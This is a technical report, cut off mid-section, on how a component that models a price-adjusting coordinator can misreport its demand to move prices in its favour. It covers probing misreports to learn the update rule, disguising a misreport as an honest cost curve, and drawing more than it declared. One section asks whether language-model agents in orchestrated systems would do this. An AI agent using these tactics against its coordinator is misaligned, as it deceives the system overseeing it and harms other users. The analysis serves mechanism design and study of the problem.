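# Strategic manipulation of iterative price updates by a component that models the coordinator

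## How a coordinator finds prices by repeated adjustment

Price-based coordination divides a scarce resource among separate users without a central plan. A coordinator announces a price per unit, and each user, or component, replies with the amount it would take at that price. If the total exceeds capacity, the coordinator raises the price; if it falls short, the coordinator lowers it. Engineers apply the method to network bandwidth, electricity and computing time. Economists call it tâtonnement, from Léon Walras's account of how markets grope towards equilibrium. The method depends on each component replying with the amount it would really take at the announced price. A component that knows how the coordinator adjusts the price may do better by strategically manipulating the updates, which means choosing its replies for their effect on the price.

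### The constraint and its price

Suppose there are $N$ components, and component $i$ bears a cost $v_i(z_i)$ when it uses an amount $z_i$. The coordinator wants the lowest total cost that exactly uses up the capacity $c$:

$$\min \sum_i v_i(z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i = c.$$

The costs are separate, and only the constraint ties the components together. Lagrange's device for loosening the tie is to drop the constraint and charge for breaking it. The result is the Lagrangian,

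$$L(z,\lambda) = \sum_i v_i(z_i) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i z_i - c\Big),$$

where the number $\lambda$ (the Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable) acts as a charge per unit of use. If the costs are convex, some value of $\lambda$ makes the constrained optimum a minimiser of $L$ as well. That value is the shadow price of the resource. It measures how fast the best achievable total cost would fall if the capacity grew a little. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, define it in the same way for a budget of language-model tokens, as the gain in total value from one extra token.

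For any price $\lambda$, the minimum of $L$ is a lower bound on the true optimum, and the shadow price is the one that gives the highest bound. The slope of this bound with respect to the price equals demand minus capacity. So a coordinator that raises the price when demand exceeds capacity is moving it toward the shadow price.

The Lagrangian also splits by component. Component $i$'s share, $v_i(z_i) + \lambda z_i$, doesn't depend on the other components, so each component can solve its own small problem once it knows $\lambda$. This method is called dual decomposition. *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to the early 1960s and credits it to Everett. The method is attractive partly because the components can solve their problems in parallel, which saves time, and partly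 because they can keep their cost functions private from the coordinator.

### The two steps, with two components

*Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) gives an example in which two components share a capacity of 1. Each component's cost is $(z_i - 1)^2$, the square of the amount by which its share $z_i$ falls short of a full unit.

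In the first step each component minimises its cost plus the price times its use, $(z_i-1)^2 + \lambda z_i$. Setting the derivative $2(z_i - 1) + \lambda$ to zero gives the demand

$$z_i = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

In the second step the coordinator moves the price by a step size $\gamma$ times the excess demand:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \gamma\,(z_1 + z_2 - 1).$$

Total demand here is $2 - \lambda$, so excess demand is $1 - \lambda$. With a step size of 1/2 and a starting price of 0, the rounds go as follows.

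| Round | Price | Demand of each | Total demand | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between the price and 1 halves every round. At a price of 1 the excess is zero, so the update rule leaves the price unchanged, and 1 is the fixed point. Each component then gets 1/2, bears a cost of 1/4 and pays 1/2, for a net cost of 3/4. The limit price also behaves as a shadow price should. If capacity rose from 1 to 1.1, the lowest total cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.405, a drop of nearly 1 per unit of extra capacity.

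Many real capacity limits are ceilings, and leaving some capacity idle does no harm. In these cases, the coordinator uses the same update but replaces any negative price with zero. Boyd's *Decomposition Methods* describes the result in market terms, with prices rising for over-subscribed resources and falling for under-subscribed ones, though never below zero. In the two-component example the ceiling binds, so both versions of the update produce the same prices.

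### When the prices settle

In the example, each round multiplies the gap by $1-\gamma$, so the price converges for any step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. With a step of exactly 1, it converges in one round. At 2, the price jumps between 0 and 2 forever, and above 2 the swings grow. Tanaka and colleagues give the general condition for convergence, which is that the costs are strictly convex and the step is small enough. Strict convexity means the cost curve has no straight stretches, so each price has a single best demand.

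Even then, demand can exceed capacity in every round before the limit, as it does in the table. *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility Maximization Problems*, a 2022 paper, presents a variant in which demand stays within capacity in every round, which matters if the coordinator may have to stop early.

Straight-line costs make the adjustment less reliable. Suppose each component can use at most one unit and loses 1 for every unit it goes without. It demands the full unit at any price below 1 and nothing at any price above 1. The function that the coordinator is maximizing now has a kink at its top, where it has no single slope. Excess demand is then only a subgradient, meaning the slope of some line that touches the function's graph at that price without crossing it. The update formula is the same, but a step need not increase the function. From a price of 0 with a step size of 0.4,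 the prices run 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and so on, with total demand alternating between 2 and 0 once the price reaches 0.8.

One remedy is to shrink the steps from round to round. Under the usual conditions, given in Jacquot (2020), *DLMP-based Coordination Procedure for Decentralized Demand Response under Distribution Network Constraints*, the steps must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The price then settles, but in the straight-line case total demand still flips between 2 and 0, so Jacquot also assumes strict convexity. The other remedy is to average over rounds, since the average demand tends to 1/2 each. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) contains convergence results for averages of both prices and allocations, with a constant step that is smaller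 the more rounds the coordinator plans to run.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) changes the component's step instead. In the form that Boyd and colleagues give for exchange problems, each component adds a penalty to its cost and its bill:

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,(z_i - \text{target}_i)^2.$$

Each component's target is its previous demand minus an equal share of the previous excess demand. The coordinator then moves the price by $\rho$ times the excess demand per component. Boyd and colleagues interpret the penalty as a commitment to help clear the market. The penalty's effect vanishes as the process converges.

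In the two-component example with $\rho = 2$ and equal starting demands, the prices are again 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The first-round demands are 0.75 each rather than 1, and the overshoot is half as large in every round. Each round multiplies the gap by $2/(2+\rho)$, which is below 1 for every positive $\rho$, so no step is too large. In general, ADMM needs costs to be convex, but not strictly convex. However, the coordinator has to send out more than a price. In Jacquot's electricity version, it also sends each component the current state of the network's side of the balance. A purely selfish component also has no reason of its own to include the penalty.

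### Allocating after convergence, or in every round

A coordinator can finish adjusting the price before it allocates anything. In the auction that Tanaka and colleagues describe, each component receives its share only after the iteration converges, and it pays the final price times that share. Until then the components' replies are only messages, so in round 1 of the table both components ask for a full unit at a price of zero, but neither receives or pays anything.

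A coordinator can also allocate resources while it is still learning the price. *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020) gives an algorithm for doing this when a stock of resources must last many rounds. In each round, a request arrives and the coordinator picks the decision with the greatest value net of the current price. If enough resources remain, it carries out the decision and deducts what was used; otherwise, the request gets nothing. The coordinator then updates the price for the next round. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a similar problem in which users' values are private. One of its cases is the sharing of graphics processors on research platforms. The Ethereum blockchain's transaction fee, which changes from block to block, is another example of a price adjusted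 during allocation.

If the coordinator allocates in every round, the same table shows actual consumption of 2 units, then 1.5, then 1.25. If the components also pay the current price, their net costs are 0 in the first round, about 0.44 in the second and 0.61 in the third, approaching 3/4 only later. The overuse adds up to 2 units however long the process runs, which is manageable under a budget spread over a hundred rounds but not under a hard limit in each round. A component has a stake in the final price when allocation waits for convergence, but when allocation happens every round it also has a stake in the prices along the way, because each reply is a purchase and use in one round helps set the price in the next.

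### Prices that someone pays, and prices that nobody pays

In Jacquot's electricity scheme, the operator of a local grid sets prices for load aggregators, companies that manage the flexible consumption of many households. The aggregators respond because these prices affect the bills they actually pay.

Other coordinators use a shadow price only in their own calculations and charge it to no one. CLEAR, a system built by Wan and colleagues, divides a fixed budget of tokens among questions put to a language model. A small predictor estimates how much reasoning each question needs before an answer becomes likely. The system then computes every question's demand itself, so there are no reports to falsify. It finds the price by bisection, halving a range of candidate prices until total demand matches the budget. It then hands out the tokens, and some questions get none. Wan and colleagues report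 up to three times the accuracy of an equal split when tokens are scarce.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) is closer to the case where manipulation could matter. It concerns trees of language-model agents that can create more agents and that share one budget for compute and another for risk. Each budget has a shadow price, and the two prices guide each agent's local choices about what to do and how many agents to create.

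An internal price works only on components designed to count it. In the two-component example, a component's true cost without the payment is $(z_i - 1)^2$, which is zero at a full unit and 1/4 at the coordinator's solution. A component that minimized only this cost would have no reason to cut its demand when the price rose. If the price is actually charged, self-interest gives the component at least some reason to cut demand.

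### The price-taking assumption

How well the procedure works depends on the assumption, made in its first step, that each component is a price-taker. At every announced price $\lambda$, a price-taker reports the $z_i$ that minimises $v_i(z_i) + \lambda z_i$ while treating $\lambda$ as a constant, as though its report affected neither the current price nor any later one. The demand formula $1 - \lambda/2$ and every number in the table depend on this assumption.

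For a component that is small relative to the resource, the assumption is close to true. Extend the example to $N$ identical components sharing a capacity of $N/2$, so that the fixed point is still a price of 1 and a share of 1/2 each. Total demand now changes by $N/2$ per unit change in price, and the process converges only if the step size is below $4/N$. A component that alters one report therefore moves the next price by less than $4/N$ times the alteration. If it permanently holds its demand away from 1/2, the final price moves by $2/(N-1)$ times the difference, a factor of 2 with two components and 0.02 with 101. The most a component can save this way shrinks faster, with the square of $N-1$. It is 1/12 with two components and roughly 0.00002 with 101, which would rarely justify the effort of working out a manipulation.

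Tanaka and colleagues generalize this result by comparing the final bill with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges a component based on the cost its presence imposes on the others. Under VCG payments, no component gains by departing from the procedure if the others follow it. They show that the two charges are nearly equal when a component's use barely changes the price that clears the market for everyone else.

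The component's share of the resource is what matters, so a thousand small users controlled by one operator count as a single large user. Tanaka and colleagues also note that many real markets have only a few large participants, each aware that it can move the price. In their two-component example, one component can cut its net cost from 3/4 to 2/3 by asking for less than its honest demand.

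## What it means for a component to lead the coordinator

In the two-component example, one component cuts its net cost from 3/4 to 2/3 by requesting 1/3 of a unit in every round, whatever the price. This works because the coordinator has committed to reacting to the component's reports. A component that chooses its reports with that reaction in mind is a leading component. The term can be confusing because the coordinator appears to go first.

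### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower, having seen it, makes its best reply. A component can take the leader's role because the coordinator gave up its freedom of choice when it adopted an update rule. Every price after the first follows mechanically from earlier reports, so a component that commits to a way of reporting also determines those prices, as long as the other components behave predictably too. Tanaka and colleagues instead call the coordinator the leader, which fits the order of messages, since the coordinator announces a price and the components answer.

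To make this exact, let $s$ be a component's reporting plan, which specifies its report after any history of prices. Given the update rule and the demand rules of the others, the plan determines a final price $\lambda(s)$ and a share $z_i(s)$. A leading component chooses $s$ to minimise

$$v_i(z_i(s)) + \lambda(s)\,z_i(s).$$

A price-taker solves the same problem, except that it holds $\lambda$ constant. If the coordinator allocates in every round, the leading component minimises its total net cost over all rounds.

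The coordinator is an unusual follower because it has no interests of its own. It responds to a steady report with the price where its update rule settles, which is the price that clears the market for the reported demand.

### Price-takers, anticipators and faulty nodes

Economists and control engineers have an older term, the price-anticipating agent. Karpowicz (2012), in *Nash Equilibrium Design and Price-Based Coordination in Hierarchical Systems*, describes a network user that uses more and more of a link until it notices its own effect on the price. The user then replaces the constant price in its calculation with the whole price function. Karpowicz and Malinowski (2013), in *Price-based coordinability in hierarchical systems with information asymmetry*, prove that some agents gain by anticipating prices.

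These papers study Nash equilibria, in which every agent anticipates its effect on prices and each agent's plan is the best reply to the others' plans. In this report, only the leading component anticipates its effect, while the others take prices as given. Both papers also analyze only the prices at which adjustment stops, so they don't cover a component that gains from the path the price takes.

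The best-known result about price-anticipating agents is Johari and Tsitsiklis's bound on efficiency loss. Each user bids a sum of money, the coordinator divides a fixed capacity in proportion to the bids, and the users' total utility at the Nash equilibrium is at most 25% below the maximum. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* extends the analysis to supply that grows with the price, where the loss is at most 34%, and recovers the 25% bound as the supply curve approaches a fixed capacity.

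In the two-component example, if both components bid money and both anticipate, each bids 1/4, the price is 1/2, and they split the resource equally. That price is half the honest one, but no efficiency is lost because the components are identical and shade their bids equally. By contrast, a lone leading component that reports quantities produces an unequal split, which wastes some of the resource, and the 25% bound doesn't apply to this case.

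A leading component differs from a faulty or malicious node in that it departs from the procedure only when it profits. Tanaka and colleagues contrast their problem with that of the Byzantine generals, the standard model in computer science of a network in which some nodes may send arbitrary messages. A malicious node in the example might report 1 in every round. The price would climb to 2, the other component would end up with nothing, and the malicious node would bear a net cost of 2, compared with 3/4 if it reported honestly. A payment rule that minimizes a component's cost when it reports honestly would stop a leading component, but not a node that is indifferent to its cost. The coordinator may not be able to distinguish these cases from the reports alone. A broken sensor stuck at 1/3 would send exactly what the leading component sends, and would keep sending it after the payments had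 changed.

### The best steady report

Suppose component 1 reports $r$ in every round, while component 2 takes prices as given and demands $1 - \lambda/2$. The price stops moving when total demand equals the capacity of 1:

$$r + 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = 2r.$$

Component 1 can thus pick any price it likes by picking $r$. Its net cost is

$$(r-1)^2 + 2r\cdot r = 1 - 2r + 3r^2,$$

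and this is lowest at $r = 1/3$, where the price is 2/3. If component 1 really were a price-taker at that price, it would ask for 2/3 of a unit. It stops at half of that because a larger share would raise the price of everything it buys.

| | Both honest | Component 1 reports 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2/3 |
| Share of component 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Share of component 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Net cost of component 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
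| Net cost of component 2 | 3/4 | 5/9 |
| Coordinator's revenue | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total resource cost | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The coordinator loses 12/36 of a unit in revenue, while component 1 saves 3/36 in cost and component 2 saves 7/36. The remaining 2/36 is waste, which appears in the last row as the rise in total resource cost. Component 2 gains more than twice as much by behaving honestly as component 1 does by manipulating.

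The process also looks healthy to the coordinator. With a step size of 1/2, the gap between the price and its resting point shrinks by a quarter in each round instead of by half, but excess demand still goes to zero.

The same calculation works for $N$ identical components sharing a capacity of $N/2$. What follows is a direct extension of the example and not a published result. If one component reports $r$ and the other $N-1$ take prices as given, the market clears at

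$$\lambda = \frac{2r + N - 2}{N-1}.$$

Putting this price into the component's net cost and minimising gives

$$r = \frac{N}{2(N+1)}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2-1}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{1}{4(N^2-1)}.$$

With $N = 2$, the best report is 1/3, the price is 2/3, and the gain is 1/12. With $N = 10$, the best report is 5/11, the price is 98/99, and the gain is 1/396, about a third of one per cent of the honest net cost. Each of the nine honest components then gains about 0.0051, about twice as much as the leader, so every component would prefer another to lead.

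### Learning the rule from prices

To compute its best report, a component needs to know how far the coordinator moves the price and how the other components respond. It can infer both from the announcements.

In the honest run with a step size of 1/2, the prices begin 0, 0.5, 0.75. A component that knows the step size can divide each price change by it to get excess demand, which is 1 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting its own reports (1 and 0.75) leaves 0 and −0.25, which is the others' demand minus the capacity at prices of 0 and 0.5. If this difference is a straight-line function of the price $\lambda$, it is $-\lambda/2$, and the component can predict that a steady report of $r$ will bring the price to $2r$. The calculation above required only this prediction. Making it took three announced prices and did not require knowing the capacity or the number of other components.

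A component that doesn't know the step size can't learn it by reporting honestly. Its honest demand is a function of the price, so a large step with unresponsive neighbours can produce the same prices as a small step with responsive ones. The component can distinguish the two cases with a small misreport in one round. After two honest rounds, it can see that the price changes are halving, and it expects the fourth price to be 0.875. If it reports 0.525 in the third round instead of the honest 0.625, the fourth price is 0.825. Lowering the report by 0.1 has lowered the price by 0.05, so the step size is 1/2.

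This is the easy case. Curved demand takes more rounds to estimate, demand with jumps takes many more, and a coordinator that adds noise to its prices makes all these estimates less precise. A component can infer only the total response of the others from the prices, not any individual response, but the total is what matters for leading.

### What is known about exploiting a learner

A coordinator that adjusts its price to past demand is a simple learner, and theorists have worked out in some detail what a well-informed opponent can gain against a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a two-player game with finitely many actions, repeated for $T$ rounds. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run no single action, played in every round, would have given it a noticeably better average payoff. Its opponent,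 the optimizer, knows this and plans accordingly. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get in a single round by openly committing to a strategy and letting the learner make its best reply.

The optimizer can provably always get within any small margin of the Stackelberg value per round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that, to do this, it need only play the same Stackelberg strategy in every round. In the pricing example, this corresponds to reporting 1/3 every round.

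Whether the optimizer can get more than that depends on the learner. Deng and colleagues showed that it can't if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner satisfies a stronger condition called no swap regret, which means it also couldn't have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. In some games, the optimizer can get more against a learner that has three actions and favours whichever has the best record so far. In their example, the optimizer spends the first half of the game building up a good record for an action that is worth nothing to it. It then switches, and the learner's accumulated scores lead the learner to choose an action that gives the optimizer 2 per round for nearly all of the second half. The optimizer averages 1 per round over the whole game, whose Stackelberg value is 0.

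A coordinator fits these assumptions only loosely. It can be treated as a player whose payoff in each round is the price times the excess demand. The slope of that payoff with respect to the price is the excess demand, so the update rule is gradient ascent, a standard no-regret method when the steps are suitably small for the length of the run. If the price has a floor of zero and a ceiling, any price in between amounts to a mixture of the two extremes, so a coordinator with one resource resembles a learner with two actions. That suggests the optimizer can do no better than a steady misreport. The fit is loose because a constant step size leaves some regret that never goes away, and because the other components respond to each price, so the leading component doesn't determine the excess demand alone.

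A theorem about bidding comes closer. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, studied a learner that bids a multiple of its value for each item. After every auction it changes the multiple by a small step times the difference between its per-round budget and what it has just paid. Like a price update, this is a deterministic correction of one number in proportion to an error, and the optimizer can predict it perfectly. With a step of order $T^{-2/3}$, the optimizer's total value over $T$ rounds exceeds its Stackelberg benchmark by at most an amount of order $T^{2/3}$, so the excess per round vanishes. (The benchmark allows the optimizer to divide the time into two phases with different strategies, since having a budget can make that worthwhile even against a learner that replies instantly.)

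The reason is partly geometric. To profit repeatedly from a learner that is still adjusting, the optimizer has to push it away and bring it back, and a single number can only return through the values it has already passed. Fikioris and colleagues turn this into a bound consisting of a constant amount per round plus a term that depends only on the current multiple, so the optimizer can't accumulate extra gains by moving the learner back and forth. With three actions, the learner's mixture can travel around a triangle without retracing its path. They give a game in which the optimizer drives a gradient learner around such a loop and averages 1/2 per round, against a Stackelberg value of 1/3. That learner adapts fast and has low regret on every stretch of rounds, so fast adaptation alone doesn't protect it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) contains a similar example.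 A coordinator with a single price is safer in this respect, but one that sets separate prices, for example for computing time and for risk, can't rely on this protection.

Even for one number, the theorem assumes that the learner's values are not too often close to zero. When Fikioris and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found a case in which the optimizer achieved nearly twice its benchmark in simulations of up to ten million rounds.

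In the two-component example, suppose the coordinator allocates and charges in every round with a step size of 1/2, and component 2 takes prices as given. Direct calculation shows that no sequence of reports can keep component 1's long-run average net cost below 2/3. If the price starts at zero, component 1 can save at most 16/9 in total relative to a net cost of 2/3 per round, however many rounds there are. With a step size of 3/2, which is still small enough for honest components to converge, component 1 can do better by alternating between reports of 2/3 and 0. The price then swings between 4/15 and 16/15, and component 1's average net cost is about 0.644.

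The terms used in this literature can mislead. Fikioris and colleagues call a learner non-manipulable if the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg benchmark. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) describes learning rules that permit no "deception bonus", meaning no gain above the same level. By that standard, the component that reports 1/3 forever has gained nothing from deception, because 2/3 is its Stackelberg cost. For a coordinator that wanted the honest outcome, the relevant benchmark is 3/4. A proof that an update rule is non-manipulable in this sense shows that a component can't beat its Stackelberg benchmark by steering prices, but it doesn't show that the component can't gain from a steady misreport.

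### The argument that leading pays

The case for expecting a self-interested component to lead rests on four premises.

1. The component's reports move the price.
2. The component can predict the movement.
3. The coordinator keeps to its update rule.
4. The component values what the movement brings.

If all four hold, and the component buys a positive amount at an honest fixed point with smooth costs, then some false report leaves it better off than the honest one. At its honest demand, a price-taker is indifferent to a very small cut because the saving on its bill just offsets the value of the use it gives up. But the cut also lowers the price of everything the component still buys, so a small enough cut leaves it better off, if only slightly.

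The weak point in the first premise is "however slightly", because among many components the gain is rarely worth the effort. Plentiful capacity has a similar effect. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) tested a fixed set of misreports in a simulated market for computing services that finds its prices by tâtonnement. At least one misreport was profitable in 171 of 600 runs, including 89 of the 150 at the tightest capacity and 2 of the 150 at full capacity. These are minimum counts, since untested misreports might have done better. In 137 of the 171 runs, the most profitable misreport was to overstate all values, the reverse of what works in the two-component example. The likely reason is that this market clears whole bundles on reported values, so overstating can win a bundle the component would otherwise have lost.

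Complexity theory raises an objection to the second premise. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) proves that finding the best plan against a standard model of learning is NP-hard, even if the optimizer must commit to one strategy. This means that no efficient method works in all cases unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. I don't think this protects a coordinator much, because a component only needs a plan that does better than honest reporting, not the best plan. Hardness results also concern the worst games in a class. The same paper finds the problem much more tractable when the learner has two actions, and the best steady report in the example takes one line of algebra.

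Wrong beliefs are a more practical obstacle. In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, Wellman and Hu simulated an exchange economy in which one agent models how the others will respond. The system reliably settled, but the outcome depended heavily on the agent's initial belief, and the agent sometimes did worse than if it had not modeled the others. The same can happen in the two-component example. Suppose component 1 is wrong about how steeply the price rises with its demand, and it corrects its forecast of the price level but never of the slope. The true slope is 2. If component 1 believes the slope is 8, it settles at a report of 1/6 and a net cost of 3/4, the same net cost as if it had reported honestly. Any higher estimate of the slope leaves it worse off than honesty, even though the final price matches its forecast.

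A component's predictions can also fail because another component is making predictions too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimizer can't secure even its Stackelberg value. If both components in the example decide to lead and report 1/3 each, total demand stays at 2/3 and the price falls in every round. If the coordinator doesn't allow negative prices, the price falls to zero, and each component bears a cost of 4/9 and pays nothing, which is a better outcome than either predicted.

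The third premise could fail if the coordinator notices the manipulation. Component 1 asks for 1/3 both at a price of zero and at a price of 2/3, which no honest component with a smooth, strictly convex cost would do. But it can reach the same fixed point by replying as an honest component with cost $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$ would, so that its demand falls as the price rises. And if the coordinator changes its rule in response to suspicious reports, it has adopted a more complicated rule, which a component may also learn. Karpowicz adds that the coordinator may not want to act, because it can be better off accepting a somewhat inefficient outcome with a price-anticipating agent than paying to restore the efficient one. In the example the inefficiency is 1/18, so a coordinator that cares about total cost and not about revenue would be worse off with a remedy that costs more than that.

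The system's designers have the most control over the fourth premise, since they may be able to decide what a component is trying to achieve. They can, for instance, build it as a price-taker. A myopic component won't accept a loss now for a better price later, though researchers disagree about whether Ethereum's miners are myopic. Removing the payment doesn't remove the motive to manipulate the price. It leads the component to overstate its demand instead of understating it, which does much more harm. If nobody actually pays the internal price, component 1's best steady report is a full unit, which drives the price to 2 and component 2's share to zero, and doubles the total resource cost from 1/2 to 1.

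### Would language-model agents do it?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language-model agents with a coordinator that updates prices by a rule. There is a theoretical model in Garnier (2026), *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, which treats the orchestration of such agents as a tâtonnement with non-negative prices. The nearest experiment is probably in Yao and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, which tested whether agents would coordinate or play selfishly when bidding repeatedly for shares of one resource. The operator divides the resource in proportion to the bids, and the agents see the history of the market as a whole but not how many rivals they have or what those rivals want. The set-up has no equivalent of a price that a coordinator adjusts by a fixed step, so it can't show whether an agent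 would infer such a rule and use it.

Studies of related markets give mixed evidence on whether language model agents would lead a coordinator. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents setting prices against a rival may pass up a profitable undercut because they expect it to lower the rival's future prices. Leading also requires giving up something now to influence a later price, but the agent would be anticipating a published formula rather than a rival's behaviour. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. The markets converged on equilibrium more slowly than human ones, or not at all. When the models decided to trade, their written reasoning tended to shift from strategy to urgency. Agents that trade out of urgency would make poor leading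 components, but a coordinator couldn't rely on them to be good price-takers either.

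## Misreporting demand and resource use

A component that leads the coordinator can misstate how much it values the resource, its demand at a given price, or how much it uses after the allocation. Its cost function determines how much it values the resource, and the demand it sends in each round should follow from that function. The coordinator can check only the last of these, the amount used, because the others are not metered.

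Misreporting value and misreporting demand are usually the same act. In dual decomposition the coordinator never sees a component's cost function, so the component misstates its value by computing its demands from a false one. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, model manipulation this way. Each agent picks a convex function to replace its true cost before the algorithm starts, and must then run the algorithm faithfully with that function. A component that makes up its demands each round has more freedom, because its answers needn't be consistent with each other, but a steady misreport doesn't require that freedom.

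### When a report binds

A report is binding if it fixes what the component gets, as the final report does in the auction that Tanaka and colleagues describe. A component that under-reports then gets less of the resource. When component 1 holds its report at 1/3 instead of 1/2, its bill falls by 10/36, but its cost from going short rises by 7/36. This shortfall cost limits how far it will under-report. A report of 0 would eliminate its bill but leave it with a total cost of 1, compared with 3/4 when it reports honestly.

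Now suppose component 1 can draw as much as it likes regardless of its report, as a program might declare a small memory requirement and then take more. Misreporting then has almost no downside for component 1, and its best report is 0. Only component 2's demand, $1 - \lambda/2$, now counts towards the total, and it equals the capacity of 1 when the price is 0, so the price settles there. The coordinator receives reports of 0 and 1, which add up to exactly the capacity. But each component's true demand at that price is a full unit, and if both take it, total use is 2, twice the capacity. Component 1's net cost falls from 3/4 to 0.

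Who or what is harmed depends on the resource. If the limit is a safety margin, such as the rated load of a power line, both components can take their full unit, which damages the line. If the resource physically can't supply more than 1 and splits the shortage equally, each component gets 1/2, the same as in the honest outcome, and only the coordinator loses, because it collects no revenue. If component 1 draws first instead, component 2 gets nothing and bears a cost of 1.

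Many real arrangements fall between these extremes, because a coordinator may tolerate or overlook small excesses. Suppose component 1 can use up to $e$ more than it reports, with $e$ no larger than 1/2, and pays the price on everything it uses. Its net cost is

$$(1 - r - e)^2 + 2r(r + e),$$

which is lowest at $r = (1-2e)/3$. With $e = 0.1$, component 1 reports 0.267, uses 0.367 and brings the price down to 0.533. Its net cost is 0.597, compared with 0.667 when the report binds exactly. A tolerance of one tenth of capacity nearly doubles what it gains over honesty, and total use exceeds capacity by the full tolerance.

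The coordinator can close this gap by updating the price from metered use instead of reports. A component that wants a lower price must then actually use less, which brings component 1 back to 1/3. Component 1 doesn't return to 1/2, because it can still lower the price by using less.

### Which way to lie

When its reports are binding, Component 1 under-reports if the coordinator charges it the price and over-reports if the price is only a signal.

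There is a continuous range between these cases. Suppose component 1 bears only a fraction $\beta$ of its bill, like a department whose parent company pays the rest. It then minimises

$$(1-r)^2 + \beta \cdot 2r^2,$$

and its best steady report is $r = 1/(1+2\beta)$. This gives 1/3 when it bears the whole bill and 1 when it bears none. At $\beta = 1/2$ it gives 1/2, which is the honest share, so a component that bears more than half of its bill under-reports and one that bears less over-reports. The reason is that half the bill, $r^2$, is exactly the cost that component 1's use imposes on component 2. Charging the full price overstates that cost for a component that can move the price, and charging nothing ignores it.

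The table combines payment with binding. Component 2 follows the prescribed demand rule throughout.

| Report binds? | Component 1 pays? | Best steady report | Price | Use of component 1 | Use of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | Any $r$ from 0 to 1 | $2r$ | 1 | $1-r$ |

In the last row, component 1's report affects neither its bill nor its share, so it has no incentive either to misreport or to report truthfully. It takes a full unit whatever it reports.

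Over-reporting is a familiar problem when scarce goods are given away free. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states had asked for more medical supplies than they needed. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) cites this case and simulates a planner that visits three agents in turn. Each agent reports its need, and the planner allocates by the rule that would be best if everyone were honest. A strategic agent chooses the report that gets it as much of its true need as possible.

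The planner's objective is a fairness score between 0 and 100%, based on the share of each agent's need that it meets. Strategic reporting lowered this score by an average of 36.4 percentage points when total supply was 0.4 of the expected need, and by 34.0 points when it was 0.6. The loss was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because the planner gave little even to agents that asked for a lot, and when they were plentiful, because it met every need anyway. Since these agents face no price and are all strategic, the simulation is better evidence for whether components over- or under-report than for how much a single leading component would harm a price-based coordinator's results.

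A component that supplies the resource and receives the price has the opposite incentive. It gains from a high price, so it overstates its costs or offers less than it could. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, simulated four suppliers moving goods over a shared road network, with the coordinator paying them shadow prices. One supplier had a cost advantage on a route to one of the two customers. It kept the advantage and earned more when it slightly overstated its transport costs, but lost the business when it overstated them further. The other three suppliers had little to gain from misreporting in either direction. When one supplier overstated its costs, the others' profits rose, just as component 2 gains when component 1 under-reports.

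Xie and colleagues also ran 30 cases in which all four suppliers misreported some of their costs by random amounts. This didn't reliably raise profits and sometimes lowered them, and the paper concludes that honesty is the prudent choice for a supplier that doesn't know its rivals' costs. That conclusion seems too strong, because random misreports are poor evidence of what a supplier could gain by choosing which costs to misreport and by how much. In the first test, the lying supplier had to add the same amount to its cost on every road. The supplier with the advantage might have done better by raising its stated cost only on the route where it had that advantage.

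### Lying and legitimate restraint

Suppose a component asks for 1/3 of a unit at a price of 2/3 and uses all of it. It may be component 1 holding down its demand to lower the price, or an honest component whose cost is $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$, which component 1 can imitate.

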